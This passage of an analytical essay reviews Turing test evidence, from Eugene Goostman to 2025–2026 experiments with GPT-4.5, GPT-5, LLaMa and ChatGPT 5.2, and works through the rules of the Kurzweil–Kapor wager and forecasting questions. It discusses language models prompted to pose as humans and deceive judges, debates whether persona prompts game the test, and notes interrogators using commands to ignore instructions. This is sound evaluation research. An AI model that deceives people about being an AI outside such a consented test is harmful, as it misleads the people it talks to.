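These conversations are limited as evidence because the public version may have been older than the one at the Royal Society, and because both men knew they were talking to a program, so they couldn't mistake a person for a machine. Another of Aaronson's readers wondered how many real people the critics would have misjudged. The answer matters for estimating Goostman's exact score against a skilled judge, but it is hard to imagine many human witnesses, of any age, saying that a camel might have three legs and then repeating the same sentence about an ant.

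### Was it cheating?

Kurzweil objected that making Goostman a foreign child was "effectively a restriction" on the conversation, which Warwick had described as unrestricted. The judges could ask about anything, but they couldn't hold it much against a boy if he didn't know the answer. Human witnesses of the same age and background would have been a fairer comparison, because they would also have made mistakes in English but would have known basic facts, such as how many legs a camel has.

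The programmers were still within the rules, because Turing's game requires the machine to deceive the judge about what it is, and in 1952 he explicitly allowed tricks. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole, exploited it elegantly and deserved his prize. Aaronson quotes Veselov as saying of Goostman that the conditions of the contest had made the task simpler and that there was "no scientific breakthrough".

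The computer scientist Hector Levesque made a different complaint in 2014. According to Bawagan, he argued that the test makes deception the goal and so leads researchers towards "cheap tricks" and away from studying real intelligence. Levesque was criticising the game itself, so replying that deception is part of the game doesn't answer him. He worried more about machines that act without thinking than about machines that deceive.

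Steve Worswick, who won the Loebner Prize five times, has written more than 350,000 rules for his chatbot over 15 years, and he says it doesn't understand what people ask it. Shieber used the phrase "cheap tricks" about the 1991 contest, which he compared to an imaginary prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. The first winner would have put big springs on his shoes, and everyone else would have built bigger springs for the next year's contest instead of inventing the wing.

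But the tricks probably did not divert much research. Shieber notes that almost all the entrants in 1991 were amateurs, because AI researchers knew that working on the prize would not advance their field. Aaronson likewise said in 2014 that chatbots were not what the AI community had been working on. The tricks may have harmed public understanding more. After the 1991 contest, some newspapers reported a breakthrough, while Epstein concluded that the field had made little progress in 25 years, but both were judging AI research by programs that had little to do with it.

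Levesque's criticism also applies much more strongly to some versions of the test than to others. In five minutes of small talk, a joke works about as well as an answer and is easier to write. The programmer has to supply real knowledge if judges ask about camels and marbles and insist on a reply. Programmers will still put some work into deception, as researchers later did when they gave language models human characters to play. The announcements of 1991, 2011 and 2014 mistakenly presented success under lenient rules as success in general.

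## Language models in tests of two to fifteen minutes and beyond

Goostman dodged the question about camels because its programmers hadn't supplied an answer. A large language model composes each reply using patterns learnt from an enormous amount of text, so it can usually say how many legs a camel has. Interrogators are more likely to identify it because its answers show too much knowledge or sound like a helpful assistant's. Since 2023 researchers have put such models through Turing tests lasting from two minutes to more than an hour, and the models' win rates have ranged from 3% to 76%.

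### The five-minute games

The best evidence that a machine can pass comes from experiments by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen at the University of California San Diego. They released their preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, in March 2025. In May 2026, the journal PNAS published the full paper, which added a set of fifteen-minute games.

The researchers first tried five prompts on seven language models. The slangy persona worked best with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, so they used that prompt with those two models in the main experiment. Because these combinations were picked as the best of many, some of their success in the trial games was probably luck. To guard against this, the researchers tested them again in the main experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance.

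They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates (average age 21), then repeated the experiment with 158 people from Prolific (average age 39). Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as witness, and nobody learnt between rounds whether their verdicts were right. Each person's four rounds as interrogator were meant to include one with each model using the persona prompt, one with either model without the prompt, and one with either ELIZA or GPT-4o.

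The prompt without a persona included recent news, the instructions that the human players saw, and facts that the participants would know, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses running that term.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 56% |
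| LLaMa, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 22% |

GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt was the only machine that interrogators in both groups picked as human significantly more often than real people. LLaMa with the same prompt reached that level only in the online group. The undergraduates picked it in 45% of games, which wasn't significantly below 50%, so it passed under Jones and Bergen's rule. But with only 108 games, its true win rate could be well below 45%.

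Every machine did 6 to 21 points worse with the undergraduates than with the online participants. The undergraduates asked more about logic and maths, while the online participants asked more about emotions and more often tried to get witnesses to say something taboo. This difference in questions can't fully explain the gap, because the undergraduates were more accurate with every kind of question except one.

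### Which questions worked

Besides making small talk, interrogators asked witnesses whether they were human in 19% of games. In 13%, they tested whether a witness was aware of its surroundings, such as the weather or the layout of the game screen.

Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that the text language models train on is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so a model can easily produce similar ones. Strange remarks and commands to ignore instructions worked better, but nobody assigned the questions at random, so this may only be because better interrogators tried them.

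When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned the witness's language (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Apart from verdicts based on a witness's ignorance, the most accurate were those based on how directly a witness handled questions. One interrogator, for example, complained that "Witness B always asks question back".

*Cultural Competence in Context*, a Finnish study, found that attention to language could harm judges' accuracy. The researchers sorted the judges' 178 verdicts by the type of reason given, then scored each type from −1 (every verdict wrong) to 1 (every verdict right).

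| Basis of the verdict | Share of verdicts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 33% | −0.35 |
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes | 41% | 0.14 |
| Known habits and limits of language models | 14% | 0.29 |
| Experience of the physical world | 8% | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 5% | −0.11 |

Colloquial Finnish was the most common language clue that judges cited. One judge decided based on a missing comma and a word like "gonna". This rule of thumb would have helped judges spot a formal chatbot, but it favours any machine told to write casually, since a model can leave out commas and use such words as easily as a person can.

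The last row is based on only nine verdicts, so it provides little evidence about whether checking for consistency works. The low count does show that people rarely tried it, although such checking is one of the main things a longer conversation makes possible.

### From five minutes to fifteen

For the longer games, Jones and Bergen used Prolific to recruit 205 people, who played 396 games. Interrogators could not stop early, so every conversation ran for the full fifteen minutes. The median game had 22 messages, or about 11 questions to each witness, compared with four in the five-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since deprecated.

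GPT-5 had a win rate of 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models used the persona prompt and passed. Their results also rule out a true win rate below 45%, at the usual 5% significance level.

The 14-point difference between GPT-4.5's 73% and GPT-5's 59% does not measure the effect of ten more minutes, because the two are different models. GPT-5 also used the same persona prompt, which Jones and Bergen had chosen partly because it suited GPT-4.5. The 73% also includes results from the undergraduates, who took no part in the longer games.

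A fair comparison keeps the model, the prompt and the source of the participants the same. Only LLaMa and ELIZA allow it.

| Machine, online participants only | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMa, persona | 90 of 139 (64.7%) | 84 of 151 (55.6%) | −9.1 points |
| ELIZA | 20 of 73 (27.4%) | 16 of 95 (16.8%) | −10.6 points |
| GPT-4.5, then GPT-5, persona | 111 of 147 (75.5%) | 89 of 150 (59.3%) | −16.2 points |

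To see whether LLaMa's drop could be chance, suppose its true win rate was the same at both lengths. The best estimate of that rate is 174 wins in 290 games, or 60%. The standard error of the difference between the two results is then

√(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/139 + 1/151)) = 0.058, or 5.8 points.

The drop of 9.1 points is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time, so the drop is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 2 points to a fall of 20, so the data are compatible with length making no difference or a large one.

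ELIZA's result adds some evidence because ELIZA is a fixed set of rules that nobody retrained between the two studies. Its drop is not statistically significant alone either (p is about 0.10), but similar drops for two machines are less likely to be luck. An average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate shows a fall of nearly 10 points. A difference that large would have about a 2% chance of occurring if length made no difference. The 2% figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the decision to combine the results came after seeing them.

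Game length may still not be the cause. In the longer study each person judged two games instead of four, and in the five-minute online games interrogators' accuracy changed with the number of games they had already played, getting worse according to Rahimov and colleagues. If so, people who play fewer games would do better however long each game lasts. The ban on early verdicts could also have helped by stopping impatient interrogators from guessing after two messages and moving on to the next round.

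If the extra conversation caused both falls, it helped interrogators in two different ways. ELIZA's win rate fell almost exactly as much as the model of accumulating evidence predicts when interrogators ask eleven questions instead of four. LLaMa's win rate also fell, but the pessimistic version of that model, in which interrogators who misread a machine go on misreading it, predicts a rise to about 73%. Some interrogators therefore probably changed their minds about LLaMa.

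Some of the five-minute games ended sooner than others. Interrogators facing LLaMa were more accurate in longer games, while those facing ELIZA were more accurate in shorter ones. These differences don't necessarily show that length affected accuracy. An interrogator who spots ELIZA at once has no reason to continue, so a correct verdict can shorten the game. In the fifteen-minute games, where nobody could leave, the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

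A better experiment would randomly assign interrogators to five- or fifteen-minute games and change nothing else. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of nine points, it would need about 450 games of each length with a single model, roughly three times as many as were played with LLaMa.

### Older models and other rules

Differences in the rules explain why earlier results seem to conflict. Rahimov and colleagues report that in the two-minute game Human or Not, whose bots fooled players 40% of the time, each player sent only four or five messages on average, and the bots had backstories and used slang and deliberate delays. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 two-party test, GPT-4 scored 54% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 50% with the same prompt.

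Three-party tests of models from that period produced very different results. Rahimov and colleagues describe ten games of about seven minutes each that Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran over WhatsApp. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. In the Canterbury experiment, 36 of 37 interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo.

In the Canterbury games, which had no time limit, Temtsin and colleagues found that interrogators took a median of 12 minutes to decide whether they were talking to a machine, and about 24 to tell a man from a woman. Only four of the 74 games ended within five minutes, which suggests to the researchers that a five-minute limit cuts people off before they have finished.

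Temtsin and colleagues found no significant effect of duration on accuracy in this experiment, although Rahimov and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer conversations improve detection. An effect would have been almost impossible to detect in the games against the machine, because only one interrogator was wrong. As in the five-minute games, interrogators stopped when they felt ready, so those who took longest may have found the decision hardest.

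The model's instructions may have mattered at least as much as the length of the test. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at Canterbury, but also to answer "in formal language for up to two sentences" and to make frequent grammatical errors, a combination few students use in chat. The 2024 prompt included instructions to use slang and send very short messages. The two experiments also differed in format, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 54% and 3% was due to the prompt.

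The result may also depend on the medium. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges correctly classified 84% of the conversations between a person and a machine.

The table lists the main typed tests in order of length.

| Test | Length | Format | Judges | Machine | Taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not, 2023 | 2 minutes | Two-party | Players of an online game | Several models, personas | 40% |
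| Simple test, 2025 | 2 minutes | Two-party | Paid online workers | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 56% |
| Two-party test, 2024 | 5 minutes | Two-party | Lay participants | GPT-4, persona | 54% (people 67%) |
| Enhanced test, 2025 | 5 minutes | Three-party | Online workers with a bonus for success | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 29% |
| Five-minute games, 2025 | 5 minutes | Three-party | Undergraduates and online participants | GPT-4.5, persona | 73% |
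| The same games | 5 minutes | Three-party | Undergraduates and online participants | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% |
| WhatsApp games, 2025 | About 7 minutes | Three-party | Interrogators in 10 games | ChatGPT-4 | 10% |
| Canterbury, 2025 | No limit, median 12 minutes | Three-party | Non-experts at a university | GPT-4-Turbo, student persona | 3% |
| Fifteen-minute games, 2026 | 15 minutes | Three-party | Online participants | GPT-5, persona | 59% |
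| The same games | 15 minutes | Three-party | Online participants | LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% |
| Finland, 2026 | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | Three-party | Volunteers from a university's database | ChatGPT 5.2, prompt by the model | 48% of decided verdicts |

The scores don't fall steadily as the tests get longer, but length may still matter, because the models, prompts and judges also change from row to row. The enhanced test of 2025, for example, is "longer" only in comparison with a two-minute test, and it used a model hundreds of times smaller than LLaMa-3.1-405B. We can't infer from its low score how a large model would do with attentive, paid judges, or from the Canterbury result that 12 minutes is enough to catch a current model.

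Temtsin and colleagues used the times from their own games to recommend a limit of 14 to 23 minutes for future tests that compare a machine with the 50% line. Jones and Bergen's longer games fall just within that range, so a critic who accepts the recommendation can't call them too short.

### Has anyone run a one-hour test?

No published experiment seems to have given interrogators a full hour to question a current language model under controlled conditions. Jones and Bergen list tests of "an hour or multiple hours" as future work, partly because such tests would show how well a model could sustain a long deception.

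The Finnish test comes closest in length, with 36 games that lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. But the median number of questions was five, only about one more than in a five-minute game. Participants also had to answer someone else's questions between asking their own, so most of the extra time was not spent on questioning.

The researchers had expected the machine to fail. Finnish makes up a small part of language models' training text, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. In an earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had struggled to pass as majority Finns. Yet judges identified the human in only 17 of the 36 final verdicts and mistook ChatGPT 5.2 for the human in 16. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked their choices as uncertain.

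The model passed under the researchers' preregistered rule because the judges did no better than chance. But this is limited evidence that judges can't tell the model from a person. With 33 decided verdicts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's win rate runs from about 32% to 65%. Even if judges were right 65% of the time, a test of this size would usually fail to detect that they were doing better than chance. The study also didn't include ELIZA, which could have shown whether these judges could recognise any machine at all.

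ChatGPT 5.2 is the most recent model named in any of these experiments, and companies have released stronger ones since.

### Is a persona prompt a way of gaming the test?

Without the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed only with the online participants. So whether the 2025 and 2026 passes count depends partly on whether that prompt is a legitimate instruction or a chatbot trick, like posing as a Ukrainian schoolboy.

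Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between Goostman and the character described in the 2024 prompt, a young person who used slang, made occasional spelling errors, wrote very concisely and "didn't take the game very seriously". Such a character can shrug off a difficult question, and its short messages give the interrogator little to examine. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that this "social engineering" could be why GPT-4 passed. Rahimov and colleagues make a similar complaint about the bots in Human or Not. They say the bots' invented personalities tested strategies of deception rather than the AI's raw ability to talk like a human.

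The charge is stronger because Jones and Bergen tried several prompts and kept the best, so some of the skill in seeming human was theirs. Their 2023 experiment tested eight versions of GPT-4 with different prompts and settings, and ELIZA scored higher than three of them. The instructions plainly made an important difference, since GPT-4 lost to ELIZA with some and nearly reached 50% with another.

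Jones and Bergen reply that every machine needs instructions of some kind. ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and that this wouldn't change what the result means.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a fair test would use no prompt. It is less effective against the complaint about this particular prompt, because the models without a persona were also told that they were in a Turing test and had to seem human, and they still did much worse. Jones and Bergen concede that this is significant and say it suggests that even very capable models couldn't easily identify on their own which behaviour people find human.

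Their results contain a better argument for the defence. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 33 points online and 41 among the undergraduates, but LLaMa's by only 18 and 19. Without the persona, LLaMa had done slightly better than GPT-4.5. If the prompt alone explained the wins, it should have helped both models about equally, so the difference must have come from each model's ability to play the part.

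GPT-4.5's character also serves a different purpose from Goostman's. The schoolboy character covered for the program's lack of knowledge, such as its inability to say how many legs a camel has. GPT-4.5 can answer that question, but without a character it answers in full, with perfect punctuation, and loses because it sounds like an AI. Its character hides this excess of knowledge and polish.

Evasion is also risky in a three-party game. Interrogators who based their verdicts on how witnesses handled questions were among the most accurate, so a model that only dodged questions would often lose to a person who answered them. LLaMa with its persona also did nearly as well over eleven questions as over four, which is some evidence that it wasn't just stalling until time ran out.

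The prompt is therefore fair if passing is meant to show only that a machine can impersonate a person, but it games the test if passing is meant to prove general intelligence. A forecasting question worded only as "pass the Turing test" can be read either way.

Researchers have begun to reduce how much a model's performance depends on the experimenter. In the Finnish test, they gave ChatGPT 5.2 the same description of the experiment that the human players got, asked it to write a prompt that would help a language model pass as human, and used that prompt in every game. If the result holds up in a larger experiment, newer models may be able to work out how to imitate a person convincingly, which GPT-4.5 apparently couldn't.

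The researchers still gave the model some help by instructing it to use about as many words as the human witness had used to answer the same question, so judges couldn't identify it by its long replies. This was a sensible way to remove a superficial clue, but a machine outside the experiment wouldn't have access to the length of the human's answers.

Another approach takes away the choice of character. *Who are you?* introduces the Personal Imitation Game, in which a language model has to imitate one particular person in front of people who know them. The researchers built the system around a member of their own team, using ten years of that person's private messages. Friends and colleagues acted as judges, talking to the system and the real person for up to ten minutes about a set problem, such as getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper. The judges picked the real person in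 13 of 20 rounds, a win rate of 35% for the machine.

With so few rounds, that result is consistent with anything from a clear failure to parity. In another ten rounds, the system and a human player both imitated the human player's friend, and interrogators chose the system seven times, which could also be chance. The rules also made impersonation easier, because interrogators had to keep to the topic and couldn't ask what they had given their friend for a birthday.

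A simpler experiment would give the human witnesses the persona prompt too. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang would have matched GPT-4.5. If they did, much of the model's lead over real people would have come from the character, but if the model still won 73% of the time, the slang alone could not explain it.

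## Long and adversarial versions written for bets and forecasts

Bettors and forecasters usually have in mind a harder test than researchers have run so far, with people who want to expose the machine questioning it for hours. Several people have written rules for such a test, and these rules differ almost as much as the researchers' experiments do.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor wager

In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, will give the $20,000 at stake to a charity the winner chooses.

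In *By 2029 no computer*, Kapor and Kurzweil disagree about what a machine can learn from text. Kapor thinks people never write down most of what they know about physical and emotional experience, so a machine that learns from books cannot fool "a smart judge bent on exposing it". Kurzweil expects machines to acquire human-level intelligence, and thinks no set of tricks could replace it in a properly designed test with a competent judge.

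Kurzweil (2002), in *A Wager on the Turing Test*, published the rules, which he prepared in consultation with Kapor. A single trial works like this:

1. A committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, called foils. The judges should not know the foils personally or by reputation.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by typed messages, for two hours each. That is eight hours per judge and 24 hours per trial, six of them with the computer.
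3. All four witnesses try to seem human, and any of them may make up a life story.
4. Each judge says whether each witness is a human or a machine.
5. Each judge ranks the witnesses from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

The computer has to meet two conditions. Under the verdict condition, at least two of the three judges must call it human. Under the ranking condition, its median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three foils. For example, if the judges rank the computer 4, 3 and 1, its median rank is 3.

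Two hours is long compared with earlier tests. At the pace of the five-minute games, a judge could ask each witness about 96 questions in that time. If each answer gave a weak clue (a d′ of 0.3), an ideal judge comparing the computer with one of the foils would be right about 98% of the time.

Kurzweil or his representative, another member of the committee, or the foundation may call a session, which consists of at least three trials. Whoever calls the session chooses the computer and has to pay for the session or raise the money, except for the final session in 2029. The foundation does not have to hold more than two sessions before the final one. Kurzweil wins if a computer passes before the end of 2029.

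A pass in any other test doesn't count. In 2014 the foundation asked on Twitter whether Eugene Goostman's result was rigorous enough to settle the bet, and Kapor replied "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Manifold's prediction market *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* also depends only on which man the foundation declares the winner.

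### How a perfect imitator would do

Suppose the computer imitates people perfectly, so each judge ranks the four witnesses at random, independently of the other judges. Suppose also that each judge calls only the lowest-ranked witness a machine. The computer can pass a trial in two ways:

- **With a median of 3 or 4.** This happens when at least two judges rank it 3 or 4, which has a probability of 1/2. At most one foil can have a median of 4, because that takes two of the three top ranks. At least two foils must therefore have medians of 3 or less, so the computer passes.
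- **With a median of 2.** The computer then needs two foils with medians of 2 or less. That is possible only if exactly one judge ranks the computer 3 or 4 and the other two don't both rank it 1. The probability of such rankings is 9/32, and two foils then have low enough medians 2/9 of the time.

The chance of passing is therefore

1/2 + (9/32 × 2/9) = 9/16, or about 56%.

The verdict condition makes no difference here, because a computer that two judges rank last would fail the ranking condition anyway. A real person in the computer's place would also fail 44% of trials.

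Now take a much weaker machine that fools each judge only 30% of the time. It meets the verdict condition in about 22% of trials:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

If judges ranked the machine last 70% of the time and gave it each of the other three ranks 10% of the time, it would meet both conditions and pass in about 12% of trials.

The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how to combine their results. The table shows how much the choice of method matters, assuming exactly three independent trials.

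| Trials the machine must pass | Perfect imitator | Weaker machine |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 92% | 33% |
| At least two of three | 59% | 4% |
| All three | 18% | 0.2% |

If one pass is enough, the weaker machine has a one in three chance of winning Kurzweil the bet in a single session. If the machine has to pass all three trials, a win would be very convincing, but a perfect imitator would usually fail. Requiring two passes is a reasonable compromise. Having more than three judges in each trial would be better still, since luck would affect the result less.

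These figures also depend on the trials being independent, which they may not be. The rules don't make clear whether the committee has to appoint new judges for each trial. If the same three people question the same computer again, they may recognise it, and a habit that gave it away in the first trial could do so again.

### What the committee would have to decide

The committee consists of Kurzweil, Kapor and a third person who represents a middle position, or people appointed in their place. If the first two members can't agree on the third, the foundation chooses one. The committee also writes the detailed procedures, including the instructions to the judges.

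Those instructions matter because the published rules don't require the judges to be experts or to try hard to expose the computer. Kapor mentions a "smart judge" only in his argument for the bet. In 2014, Kurzweil complained that five-minute conversations were very likely to fool naive judges, according to The Daily Dot. His own rules give judges much more time, but a committee could still choose naive ones.

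Judges don't have to call exactly one witness a machine, either. If they were as suspicious as the 2024 interrogators, who judged real people to be human only 67% of the time, a perfect imitator would meet the verdict condition about 75% of the time. If they called every witness human, any machine would meet that condition, and only the ranking would test it.

The definition of a human is also a problem. Judges and foils must be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, whether through implants or "the use of an external computer". This probably prevents judges from running the answers through a detection program, but it is less clear whether they could practise with a chatbot beforehand.

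The committee could fix some of these gaps. Kurzweil and Kapor may also agree to change the general rules, but only if they find them inconsistent, unfair, impossible to carry out or contrary to Turing's intent of testing for human-level intelligence. If either man is unavailable, the committee can make the change.

### "Long, informed, adversarial"

Matthew Barnett, who had written a forecasting question about the wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), later wrote his own definition of a demanding test. It forms the basis of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events. The title's three adjectives have specific meanings:

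- **Long:** the AI communicates with judges for "at least two consecutive hours".
- **Informed:** all the judges and human witnesses have "an expert-level understanding of contemporary AI" and of "the ways in which contemporary AI systems fail".
- **Adversarial:** the judges make "a good-faith attempt", to the best of their abilities, "to successfully unmask the AI as an impostor". The human witnesses try equally hard "to demonstrate that they are humans".

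Making the human witnesses experts is a clever addition because they know the usual signs of a language model and can avoid showing them. Everyone on the human side also understands that their job is to make the AI lose, which rules out witnesses who type one-word answers out of boredom or pretend to be a bot as a joke.

The pass mark is lenient. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least 20% of the human witnesses. In the definition's example, there are five human witnesses, so the AI needs to beat only one of them. It would pass if at least half the judges picked a human as their best guess for the impostor.

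Judges guessing at random among six witnesses would pick the AI about 17% of the time. Under this rule, the AI would still pass if they picked it 50% of the time. Suppose judges find each human equally suspicious and the AI five times as suspicious. They would pick the AI in half of the six-witness games, but in a three-party test against one human they would pick it five times out of six. Its win rate in that test would be 17%, well below Turing's 30%. Reaching even 17% against experts over two hours might be hard, but it would not show that the experts can't tell the AI from a person.

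The number of human witnesses changes how hard the test is. If there is only one, the AI has to beat that person according to at least half the judges to meet the 20% threshold, which is the 50% standard of a three-party test. Adding four more people would make the test much easier, because the AI would still have to beat only one of the five.

The definition doesn't set a minimum number of judges or games, and it leaves unclear whether the AI has to spend two hours with each judge or whether a panel could share the two hours. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of a pass, provided that Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. They could reject a test with one judge, but forecasters can't be sure in advance how many judges would be enough. A company could also run many tests and publish only the first success, so readers would need to know the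 number of earlier failures to judge any result fairly.

### The Loebner silver medal

Metaculus uses an older standard in its question about the first "weakly general AI" system. A single system must "reliably" pass a test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize". It must also do well on tests of common-sense reasoning and school mathematics, and learn to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

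According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), the Loebner silver medal offered $25,000 to a program that could fool half the judges in text conversation. No program ever won it. The threshold stayed at half, but the length of the conversations changed. TechNewsWorld gives the same requirement for the 2008 contest, which used five-minute conversations. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reports that the 2018 final had four judges, four programs and four rounds, so each program could meet every judge once. In each round, a judge spent 25 minutes questioning one program and one human. The contest dropped its judges in 2019 and then ended, so Metaculus's standard depends on a prize that nobody can win any more.

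The essay treats the 2018 format as the intended one, which is a sensible reading, though others are possible. A program that could fool half the judges in five minutes might fail in 25 minutes.

The meaning of "reliably" is a bigger difficulty. In the 2018 format, a perfect imitator has a 50% chance of fooling each judge and needs to fool at least two of four, so it would succeed 69% of the time (11 times out of 16). The essay points out that even a perfect program would sometimes lose by chance, and raises the question of how the organisers would have allowed for this.

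If "reliably" means winning nine times out of ten, a machine would have to fool each judge about 68% of the time, so it would have to seem more human than people do. A typical human entered in place of the machine would miss the silver medal almost a third of the time, even though Metaculus describes the tasks in the question as "easily completable by a typical college-educated human".

A single win would be weak evidence. A program with a 30% win rate would fool at least two of four judges about 35% of the time. With twelve judges, as in 2008, it would fool at least six only about 12% of the time, while a perfect imitator would do so about 61% of the time. The better reading of "reliably" is probably that the machine's true win rate should be at least about 50%. Experimenters could establish this over many games without requiring the machine to win nearly all of them.

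According to the essay, the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. Judges can adapt their questions to any weakness they find, while the other tasks stay the same. The clause doesn't specify how expert the judges should be or whether they know the human witnesses. Knowing them would make the contest considerably harder for the machine, according to the essay. A judge could ask about something only a friend would know.

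Metaculus also opened a question about the medal itself in September 2021, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal...*, and later resolved it as "Ambiguous", which is sensible given that the prize was discontinued. That resolution doesn't settle the question about weakly general AI, which requires only a test of the same type.

### Two hours with pictures and sound

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) uses a stronger standard. The AI must "reliably pass a 2-hour, adversarial Turing test" in which participants can send "text, images, and audio files", as they would in an ordinary messaging app. The organisers tell the judges to ask interesting and difficult questions. Manifold's question of the same name copies these criteria.

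Images and audio give judges many new ways to test a witness. A judge could send a photograph of a badly assembled chair and ask what went wrong, or hum half a tune and ask the witness to hum the rest. A judge could also ask for a photograph of the witness's left hand holding a spoon next to today's newspaper. To fake this convincingly, a machine would have to get the hand, the spoon and the date right. A human witness might refuse in order to stay anonymous, and the machine could then refuse too. The organisers would therefore need to decide which requests witnesses must accept.

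The clause requires a two-hour test but doesn't state how many judges the AI has to fool or how many human witnesses take part. One experimenter could use Turing's 30% as the pass mark and another could use 50%, and both could claim to have followed the wording.

"Adversarial" also has a narrower meaning here than in Barnett's definition. It refers to the organisers' instructions to the judges, who need not be experts. Manifold's *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test primarily use text?* uses similar wording but requires the judges to be "AI experts" who understand the weaknesses of AI. Their questions should be "designed to advantage human participants". That version requires the AI to be able to pass "reliably" but accepts one demonstration of a pass, even in a test that is only "sufficiently similar". A single demonstration cannot establish reliability unless it includes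 many games.

### Manifold's "high quality" test

Manifold's *AGI When?* resolves to the year in which an AI exists that is "capable of passing a high quality, adversarial Turing test". It uses Barnett's definition of "adversarial" but specifies no test length, number of judges or pass mark of its own. For "proposed testing criteria", it refers readers to either the Kurzweil–Kapor wager or a Metaculus question by Barnett, with a note that the criteria are "still in draft form".

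A machine could pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose three judges question one machine and three humans, and every judge ranks the machine 2, just above the least human witness. Each judge rates it more human than one of the three people, or 33%, so it easily meets Barnett's pass mark. But it fails the wager's ranking condition. At most one human can be ranked 1 by two or more judges, so at least two humans have medians above the machine's.

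The market's question is also about when an AI is "capable" of passing, not when one passes. A trader asked in the comments how anyone could know that current AI wouldn't already pass, since nobody seemed to be planning a test. Another trader took "high quality" to mean AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as human witnesses and hours for each interview. That reasonably describes a demanding test, but the market's criteria don't require doctorates.

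If a machine hasn't taken the test, someone has to decide whether it would pass. Shorter tests can inform that decision, but they can't show how the machine would answer the judges' questions in the second hour.

### The tests side by side

The last column of the table gives a perfect imitator's chance of passing once, assuming that judges rank or choose at random.

| Test | Length | Judges | Pass mark | Main gap | Perfect imitator |
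|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | 2 hours per witness for each judge | Three people the committee chooses | Two of three judges fooled, and a median rank at least equal to those of two of three humans | How to combine trials; what to tell judges | 56% per trial |
| Metaculus, "long, informed, adversarial" | At least 2 consecutive hours | Experts on AI who try to expose it | Half the judges rate it above at least 20% of the humans | Number of judges, humans and games | 84% with three judges and three humans |
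| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Not stated; 25 minutes per pair in 2018 | Not stated | Half the judges fooled, "reliably" | Length; meaning of "reliably" | 69% with four judges |
| Metaculus, "general AI" | 2 hours, with images and audio | People told to ask difficult questions | Not stated | Pass mark | Depends on the pass mark |
| Manifold, "high quality" | Not stated | People who try in good faith to expose it | Not stated | Which of two other tests to follow | Depends on the test |

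A pass under the wager's rules would be good evidence that a machine can keep up a human character for hours, especially if it passed more than one trial. It could be much weaker evidence of general ability, because two hours of friendly conversation with each judge would test the machine's consistency and memory but might never touch on a subject such as chemistry.

Barnett's test would provide the best evidence of how well experts can detect an AI, as long as the organisers reported how often judges identified it, not just whether it passed. Experts on AI may concentrate on questions that expose language models. Passing would show that a machine is hard to detect, not that it has expert knowledge of medicine or law.

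The silver-medal test is closer to the experiments researchers have already run. If a machine fooled half the judges in 25-minute rounds, that would be evidence that it can pass for a stranger in a fairly short conversation, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for two hours.

The general-AI test could support a broader claim about what a machine can understand and produce if judges use the images and audio it allows. If everyone only types, it is a two-hour text test. Manifold's market can't support any particular claim until its creators choose a protocol, because "high quality" doesn't specify what the machine has to do.

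## The Turing test as a forecasting milestone

Most people who have predicted when a machine will pass the Turing test had no rules comparable to the wager's. In the 2009 survey, some respondents had to ask the researchers what the question meant.

### Twenty-one answers from 2009

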